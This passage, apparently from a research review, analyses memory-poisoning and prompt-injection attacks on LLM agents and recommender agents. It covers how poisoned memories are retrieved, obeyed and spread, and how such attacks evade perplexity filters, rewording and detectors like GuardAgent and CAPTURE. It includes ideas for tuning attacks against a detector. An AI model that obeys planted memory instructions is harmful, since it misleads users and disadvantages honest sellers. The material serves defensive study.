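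Poisoned memories can also multiply without further action by the attacker. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, the system may record that action as a new memory. In MemoryDojo, entries that appeared or became poisoned after the original write were present in 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved any poison. A filter for exact duplicates would miss most of these entries if their wording had changed. Similarly, a customer in the CD shop could buy the promoted CD, and reflection would then add a reason for this genuine purchase to both the customer's memory and the CD's.

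### Whether the agent retrieves it

The next table gives MemoryDojo's results on GPT-5.6 Luna for tasks in a single field. The first figure in each cell is for a basic poisoned text and the second is for an optimised one. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, optimised the text over several rounds using a description of the memory system and results from a practice environment. To do the same, an attacker would need to know which memory system the victim uses.

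| Memory system | What a search returns | Runs in which it was written | Later tasks that retrieved it | Obeyed when retrieved | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 99% → 98% | 90% → 93% | 23% → 47% | 21% → 44% |
| Graphiti | Short facts about relations | 98% → 100% | 33% → 31% | 23% → 30% | 8% → 9% |
| Letta | A core that is always shown, plus search results | 99% → 96% | 65% → 72% | 24% → 64% | 15% → 46% |
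| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% → 77% | 57% → 72% | 14% → 29% | 8% → 21% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 98% → 99% | 86% → 93% | 24% → 32% | 20% → 30% |

The last column is the product of the previous two. Graphiti's low figure comes mainly from its low retrieval rate, since the model followed the basic poison about as often with Graphiti as with A-MEM. Memora's retrieval is more vulnerable because a search that finds a harmless fact can follow its link to the original session and return the poison stored there.

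These runs began with an empty memory, which helps the attacker. Yang and colleagues also ran tasks from mixed fields after filling the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations. Compared with the same tasks on an empty memory, retrieval of the poison fell from 70% to 38% on A-MEM and from 56% to 8% on Letta, where it then affected no later tasks. On Memora, the poison affected only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of runs had at least one affected task, so a low rate per task can still affect many users over time.

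Retrieval was high in the study by Torres and colleagues, averaging about 94% with GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, possibly because their agents' memories held only 32 events from a simulated working week. The re-test of MINJA fits this explanation, since a few relevant genuine records nearly stopped the attack.

A large memory can protect a recommender only where the recommender searches it. In a large shared pool such as AMEM4Rec's, genuine shopping patterns would compete with an attacker's to be retrieved. AgentCF doesn't search for item memories. It puts each candidate CD's memory into the prompt, however many other memories the shop holds.

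### Whether the model acts on it

In MemoryDojo, models mostly ignored the attacker's basic text when they retrieved it. Optimising the text helped the attacker mainly by making models more likely to obey it. On Letta, obedience rose from 24% to 64%.

Poison is also more effective when it is relevant to the task. In the mixed sequences, GPT-5.6 Luna with A-MEM obeyed retrieved poison 27% of the time when the task was in the field the attacker had targeted, and 5% of the time otherwise. An instruction about bank transfers, for example, has little bearing on a hotel booking. A recommender lacks this protection because every ranking is the kind of task promotional text is written for.

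How an agent uses its memories also affects the outcome. Torres and colleagues found that agents carried out the attacker's aim about 60% of the time on average, but ExpeL did so only 28% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. They suggest that ExpeL treats memories as examples rather than established facts. But ExpeL was also the agent that obeyed the blunt injection 92% of the time, so its design protects against only some styles of text.

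Yang and colleagues reused the texts optimised on GPT-5.6 Luna to attack three other models. The table gives the share of later tasks affected.

| Memory system | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 24.0% | 28.9% | 33.9% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 4.9% | 35.3% | 15.1% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 2.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
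| Memora | 29.8% | 48.7% | 38.8% | 31.7% |

The choice of memory system changed the outcome at least as much as the choice of model. With every model, the most exposed system was more than 30 percentage points worse than Graphiti. No model was safest with every memory system. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate with four of the systems but the highest of all with Memora. With Letta, GLM-5.3 Flash retrieved the poisoned memory in every later task but followed it in only 15% of them.

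Where a memory system uses a language model to write its memories, the model being tested also did that writing, so the table doesn't show whether a model resisted the poison or dropped it when summarising. A shop that tests one combination of model and memory learns little about how another would behave. It also can't predict a current recommender's results by scaling DrunkAgent's results on GPT-3.5 Turbo up or down.

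### Why AgentRAG resisted DrunkAgent better than AgentCF

The DrunkAgent attack got its target item ranked first for fewer customers on AgentRAG than on AgentCF in all three datasets. In the DrunkAgent study, Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to AgentRAG's "advanced retrieval mechanisms" but did not test their effect separately.

Across all datasets, the target came first somewhat more often on AgentCF (86 of 294 rankings) than on AgentRAG (62 of 294). With ordinary descriptions, it came first in 12 on each. If the rankings were independent, a gap this large between AgentCF and AgentRAG would appear by chance about 2% of the time, though no single dataset shows a clear difference.

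AgentRAG searches the customer's old self-descriptions, not the item memories, so retrieval can't have kept the seller's poisoned description out of the ranking prompt. AgentRAG does add a passage about the customer's past tastes, which could lead the model to rank another CD higher. If so, the attack fails at the last stage, when the model ranks the CDs and disregards the seller's text.

This version of the explanation is plausible, but two comparisons count against it. Evidence about the customer should also weaken the six older text attacks, yet they put the target in the top three almost as often on AgentRAG (231 of 1,764 rankings) as on AgentCF (255). The later tests in VirusCascade count against it more strongly. In three of four datasets, DrunkAgent gave its target more exposure on AgentRAG than on AgentCF, and on CDs the exposure was 38% on AgentRAG and 1% on AgentCF.

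AgentRAG uses the candidates' descriptions as search queries, so its search may strengthen or weaken an attack depending on how the description is written. A vague boast might bring back old remarks that favour a rival, while a description built around common reasons for liking popular CDs might bring back a remark that supports the target. Replacing the retrieved passage with a random one from the same customer's archive would show whether the search matters or whether any extra text about the customer has the same effect. Until someone runs that test, it is best to treat AgentRAG's resistance as a finding about three particular items.

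### Whether a more useful memory is easier to poison

Dash and colleagues conclude that saving and retrieving memories freely makes agents both more useful and more exposed to memory corruption. They measured the exposure but not the usefulness.

In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues asked each agent a question about the earlier conversations after the runs with a filled memory. A-MEM and Memora answered best, with 77% and 75% correct, and they were also the two systems on which poison affected the most later tasks. This pattern did not hold among the lower-scoring systems. Mem0 had the lowest score, at 64%, but was more exposed than Graphiti, which scored 70%.

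Zou and colleagues found a similar association across 36 combinations of memory type and kind of information. The more useful a memory was when clean, the more harm the worst edit could do. This makes sense, since a model that relies heavily on its memory will also rely on the false parts.

Recommender designers face the same choice when they decide how widely to share memories. MemRec's spreading step made its rankings slightly more accurate, but it could also carry a fake purchase to neighbouring customers. It is not known how much more vulnerable to fake purchases a shop becomes in exchange for the known gain in accuracy.

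### Why a success rate does not measure harm

Two attacks can succeed equally often and do very different amounts of damage. Zou and colleagues measure the damage by running the same task with a clean memory and an edited one. Each task $q$ has $m$ checks, and $c_j$ is how fully the agent satisfies check $j$, from 0 to 1. The loss and the harm are

$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j \qquad\qquad \text{CMR} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{clean}}\right]$$

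CMR stands for counterfactual memory regret. In one task, the agent must email a client a summary with the minutes attached. An edited memory makes the agent use the wrong address, but the summary and attachment are still correct. One of the three checks fails, so the loss rises from 0 to 0.33.

To see whether success and harm go together, Zou and colleagues chose attacks from the same fixed set of edits in three ways.

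| How the attack was chosen | Success rate | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57.6% | 0.683 |
| For the highest success rate | 75.3% | 0.696 |
| For the greatest harm | 71.3% | 0.783 |

Selecting for success rate made attacks succeed much more often but barely increased the harm. Selecting for harm instead did considerably more damage, with a success rate four points lower.

An attack can have a success rate above zero even when it improves the agent's average performance. Zou and colleagues adapted DrunkAgent to the profile memories of general agents and ran each task once with a clean memory and once with the altered one. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo's office and banking tasks, the agent succeeded with the clean memory and failed with the altered one in 10.6% of all pairs of runs. The average CMR was still −0.136, because the altered memories improved performance in other pairs by more than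 they reduced it in these. On airline and retail customer-service tasks, the adapted attack had a CMR of 0.255. Its success rate there was 70% among pairs in which the agent succeeded with the clean memory.

Hit ratios have the same limitation, because they count the customers who see the target but don't measure what it displaced. Suppose an attack puts a target CD first for 40% of customers, so HR@1 is 0.4. The harm to each of these customers is the fall in NDCG@10 for the CD they would really have bought. If that CD drops from first place to second, the score falls by 0.37, and the average harm across all customers is 0.15. If it drops from ninth to tenth, HR@1 is still 0.4, but the average harm is only about 0.005.

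The DrunkAgent experiments can't distinguish these cases, because their lists contained only items the customer had never bought. The VirusCascade lists included the customer's actual next choice, so a similar test could measure both the loss to customers and the seller's gain.

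## How well the attacks escape notice

The results so far assume that nobody intervenes, but in a real shop a moderator could delete a suspicious listing, an engineer could correct a corrupted memory, or a customer could complain. Researchers often call their attacks stealthy, but they use the word in four different senses, and evidence that an attack is stealthy in one sense doesn't show that it is stealthy in the others.

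| What stays hidden | Who might otherwise notice | Where researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| The crafted text reads like normal writing | A moderator or filter checking new listings | DrunkAgent and six older text attacks |
| The stored entry looks like any other memory | An engineer or program auditing the memory store | OEP, and the planted preferences in the CAPTURE tests |
| Recommendations as a whole stay as accurate as before | Staff monitoring the system's performance | DrunkAgent and MINJA |
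| The agent doesn't mention what it has saved | The user | MemGhost |

Of the attacks named in the table, only DrunkAgent targets recommender agents. Keeping the agent quiet matters mainly when it holds conversations with users. MemGhost had to train its emails to do this, whereas AgentCF updates its memories after each purchase without messaging the customer.

### Perplexity and fluent advertising

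To judge whether DrunkAgent's descriptions read naturally, Yang and colleagues computed their perplexity under GPT-Neo, an older open model. They report that it was lower than for the six older attacks and conclude that the descriptions are fluent and hard to notice.

A short calculation shows what this measure rewards. Suppose a model gives the four words of a phrase probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The perplexity is

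$$\text{PPL} = (0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.4)^{-1/4} = 0.004^{-1/4} \approx 4.0$$

A typo in the third word might cut that word's probability from 0.1 to 0.0005, which would raise the perplexity to about 15. In a 40-word description, the same typo would raise the perplexity by only 14%, because the average covers ten times as many words.

The comparison therefore favoured DrunkAgent from the start. Most of the older attacks made small changes to a one-line description, in some cases adding errors, while DrunkAgent replaced it with a paragraph that GPT-4 had polished. Exaggerated praise is also very common on shopping sites, so a language model can predict it easily. An honest listing full of model numbers and abbreviations could easily score worse.

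Yang and colleagues also don't say whether they scored the complete DrunkAgent description, which contains the trigger and the instructions that block memory updates, or only the trigger. Their formal definition of an adversarial description includes both parts, but they explain the attack's stealth by saying that the texts are meaningful and coherent, which fits only the trigger.

An example in the GuardAgent study describes a guitar tuner. In it, 21 words praise the tuner and 32 words, surrounded by dividers and rows of exclamation marks, give orders to the model. The complete text still might not have high perplexity, because the orders are in plain English and a language model readily predicts another exclamation mark after the first few. A human reader would easily notice the orders, but the stealth tests relied on automatic measures, and no shoppers or moderators were asked to read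 the descriptions.

### Why average accuracy hardly moves

Yang and colleagues also compared each recommender's overall performance before and after the attack, using HR@3. They found no drastic change across the systems and datasets, which they take as further evidence that the attack is hard to notice.

The finding is believable, but it follows largely from how few listings the attack changes. In the CD sample, the seller changed one listing out of 777. If each customer's test list held the CD they bought and nine random others, that listing would appear in only about one list in a hundred. Even if it jumped to first place in one of those lists, it would push the CD the customer bought out of the top three only if that CD had been third.

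Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect an attack that promotes one item. Tracking how often each item ranks first would be more useful. On AgentCF, the attack made the poisoned CD rank first eight times as often. A jump like that soon after a seller edits a listing would stand out, although a popular new release might cause a similar one.

### Rewording the description

Instead of trying to detect attacks, a platform could have a language model reword every description to try to break attacks that depend on exact phrases. Yang and colleagues tested this with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. DrunkAgent still promoted its targets, and did better than older attacks did without rewording. On office products, rewording even made the attack stronger. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the substituted words happened to be more persuasive. The office test apparently had a single target,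 so the improvement could be specific to that item.

It makes sense that the trigger survived, because a faithful paraphrase of a claim to first place still makes that claim. It is harder to see how the trigger stayed protected from memory updates. If o1 reworded the whole listing before the shop stored it, o1 could have turned the protective commands into harmless prose, or obeyed them and returned only the trigger. Either way, the trigger would have lost its protection, and the attack had almost no effect without that protection in the ablation tests.

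The attack worked anyway, so o1 probably either preserved the meaning of the commands or reworded the item's memory after the update. If it did the latter, the test is weak evidence about what would happen if a shop reworded listings as sellers uploaded them.

### What a trained detector catches

In November, Yang and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on DrunkAgent, published GuardAgent, a detector that writes its own rules for recognising manipulated item text. It starts with a few general rules drafted by a language model, covering such things as exaggerated claims and false urgency. It then improves them as follows:

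1. The detector sees one normal text and one manipulated text, decides which is manipulated, and explains its choice.
2. The program compares the choice with the correct answer and saves any mistake.
3. After three mistakes, GPT-5 examines them together. It looks for features of the normal texts that caused false alarms and for signs of manipulation that the detector overlooked.
4. GPT-5 revises the rules. Its instructions tell it to refine existing rules where possible before adding new ones.

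During detection, GPT-5 judges each text on its own, not as part of a pair. It receives the text, the final rules and the three most similar labelled examples from training, and decides whether the text is malicious. This fits the error rates on Amazon products, which were 3% for false alarms and 12% for missed attacks. If the detector had to pick one text from each pair, the two rates would be equal, because every wrong pick would produce one false alarm and one missed attack.

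Yang and colleagues used data on musical instruments from Amazon and local businesses from Yelp. In their main test, they covered the six older attacks, which altered titles instead of descriptions. They used 70% of the examples for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the share of manipulated titles each detector caught and the share of normal titles it wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Amazon: caught | Amazon: false alarms | Yelp: caught | Yelp: false alarms |
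|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Language model alone | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Language model with fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Language model with random examples | 69% | 5% | 54% | 2% |
| Language model with similar examples | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| Smaller model trained as a classifier | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

The perplexity threshold missed nearly all the manipulated titles, even though some of the attacks inserted typing errors. The researchers set it to flag fewer than 1% of normal texts, and it then caught barely more manipulated titles than random flagging would have. This is probably because real product titles can be irregular too. One normal title in the study strings together a brand, a measurement, an abbreviation and a list of guitar accessories, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging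 such a title will also miss a misspelled one.

GuardAgent did well against typing errors, punctuation and added praise, but less well against synonym replacements. A synonym in a title often looks like a seller's normal choice of words. GuardAgent had more difficulty on Yelp than on Amazon because business names follow fewer conventions than product titles.

Much of GuardAgent's success comes from the labelled examples. A language model that saw similar examples but had no learned rules caught 79% of the manipulated Amazon titles and 65% of those on Yelp. The learned rules raised these rates by 9 and 3 percentage points and reduced false alarms. Without studying mistakes in batches, the detector caught only 67% and 49%.

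Yang and colleagues then trained GuardAgent on only the six older attacks and tested it on DrunkAgent descriptions. It caught all the DrunkAgent descriptions with a negligible rate of false alarms, so DrunkAgent, though designed to be stealthy, was easier to detect than misspelled titles.

GuardAgent's explanation for the guitar tuner example suggests why. It first cites the exclamation marks, capital letters and dividers, which all belong to the blocking instructions, and then the claim to the top ranking and the vague description of the tuner's features. The blocking instructions keep the trigger in memory, but they also help to expose it. Leaving them out would make the listing less conspicuous but the attack much weaker.

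The test doesn't show whether GuardAgent would recognise the trigger alone, as an audit of the memory store would have to after the first purchase. OEP often succeeded against other agents even when a language model inspected their stored memories. VirusCascade's descriptions would also be a useful test, because they promote an item without giving the model any commands.

The normal descriptions in this part of the study were also unusually easy to recognize as harmless. The one shown with the tuner attack gives only the product's name and category. A detector that passes such a line could still flag an honest seller's enthusiastic description, so the low false-alarm rate may not hold for real descriptions.

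### From a balanced test to a whole catalogue

About half of the texts in GuardAgent's main test were manipulated. In a shop, the share would presumably be far smaller, and most of the flagged listings could then be honest. If $\pi$ is the share of manipulated listings, $r$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of flagged listings that really are manipulated is

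$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 100 of a shop's 10,000 listings were manipulated, GuardAgent would catch 88 and flag about 297 honest ones, based on its rates on Amazon products. Only 23% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 97% in the balanced test. Based on its Yelp rates, it would catch 68 and wrongly flag about 99, so 41% of its alarms would be correct.

A shop could still use such a detector to choose which listings a person should check. Yang and colleagues recommend human review when a decision has serious consequences, because a false alarm can harm an honest seller.

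The attacks in these tests were not designed to evade GuardAgent. DrunkAgent's search already scores each draft on a surrogate recommender, and a seller could add a detector similar to GuardAgent and discard any draft it flags.

### Telling a planted taste from a real one

Customer profiles are also difficult to check because people's tastes change. If a shopping assistant's memory suddenly records that a lifelong rock fan prefers jazz, the customer may have discovered jazz, bought a present for someone else, or made a joke. An attacker may also have planted the preference in a page the assistant read. The stored sentence could be identical in every case.

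CAPTURE, a system released in September for personal assistants, tries to distinguish between these possibilities, but it has not been tested on a recommender. It tracks how each belief about the user has developed and how much time has passed between events. When a new claim contradicts a stored belief, the system can keep the old belief, replace it, limit it to a particular situation, add the new claim alongside it, quarantine the claim or ask the user. A quarantined claim cannot affect any reply, and the system deletes it after about 14 days unless further evidence supports it. Of the attacks CAPTURE blocked, 58% ended this way.

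*CAPTURE* reports a test on 480 artificial conversation histories from 96 simulated users. Some contained real changes of preference, some jokes, typing errors or weak hints, and some planted claims. In the table, an attack counts as successful only if the planted preference later changes a reply.

| Method | Successful attacks | Real changes followed | Jokes, errors and hints saved as preferences |
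|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent statements | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Accept only what arrives from the user | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| A standard model trained on the same labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

The standard model came fairly close to CAPTURE, so labelled examples of real and planted changes account for much of the improvement. The success rates also leave out planted claims that are stored but don't change a reply. With CAPTURE, 18.8% of planted claims entered usable memory, but only 11.5% also changed a reply.

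The simplest of the four defences is a check that accepts only what comes from the user, and how well it works depends on how the planted text arrives.

| Attack | Source check | CAPTURE |
|---|---|---|
| Planted claim in a document or tool result | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Planted claim in a summary | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Planted claim that the user pastes into the conversation | 43.6% | 17.5% |
| All three, written by 12 outside testers | 26.3% | 18.3% |
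| All three, reworded to get past the defence | 22.1% | 24.7% |

The source check did better than CAPTURE on untrusted documents and tool results. It failed when the user copied a passage containing the planted claim, because the system then recorded the user as the claim's source. It also rejected some real changes that reached the agent indirectly, such as through a summarised document.

#### A limit on simple checks

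*CAPTURE* includes a proof that such errors are unavoidable for any rule that uses only two facts about a claim, namely the channel it came through and the time since the agent last confirmed the belief it contradicts. Let $A$ be the set of cases that the rule accepts. The rule makes errors when it accepts planted claims, at rate $P_{\text{planted}}(A)$, and when it rejects real changes, at rate $1 - P_{\text{real}}(A)$. Their sum is

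$$P_{\text{planted}}(A) + 1 - P_{\text{real}}(A) = 1 - \big[P_{\text{real}}(A) - P_{\text{planted}}(A)\big] \ge 1 - \text{TV}$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest value the difference in brackets can take across all choices of $A$. If attackers can perfectly imitate the timing and channels of real changes, TV is zero and the two error rates add up to at least 100%. A rule can then reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

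The researchers estimated a total variation distance (TV) of 0.335 on 480 matched pairs of real and planted changes, which puts the minimum total error at 66.5%. The source check accepted 20.8% of the planted claims and rejected 45.6% of the real changes, so it was at that minimum for this sample. A separate classifier that read the whole history had error rates that added up to only 33% on a held-out part of the data. The history therefore contains useful evidence beyond the channel and timing.

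#### Attackers who know the detector

CAPTURE lost its security advantage over the source check when the attacker could study it. The attacker had a copy of the trained model, wrote 32 versions of each planted claim, and chose the one the copy was most likely to accept. This raised the success rate against CAPTURE from 11.5% to 24.7%. The rate against the source check was 22.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant, but the source check followed fewer of the users' real changes.

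Patient attackers are also hard to detect. About a fifth of the successful attacks on CAPTURE repeated a small shift in preference over many turns, which looks much like a person's taste slowly changing. The Like Trap moves a social-media feed away from a user's interests in similarly small steps.

The team that built CAPTURE also produced the test histories, although a different language model wrote the final test set. It also collected real histories from 40 people over two to three weeks, then inserted 240 attacks into them. The attacks succeeded 12% of the time against CAPTURE and 15% against the source check, a difference well within the uncertainty of the two estimates.

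A source check would do little to protect a recommender's item memories. The shop already knows who wrote the description of *Counterparts*. But sellers submit honest and manipulated descriptions through the same channel, so a rule based on that channel would have to accept both or reject both.
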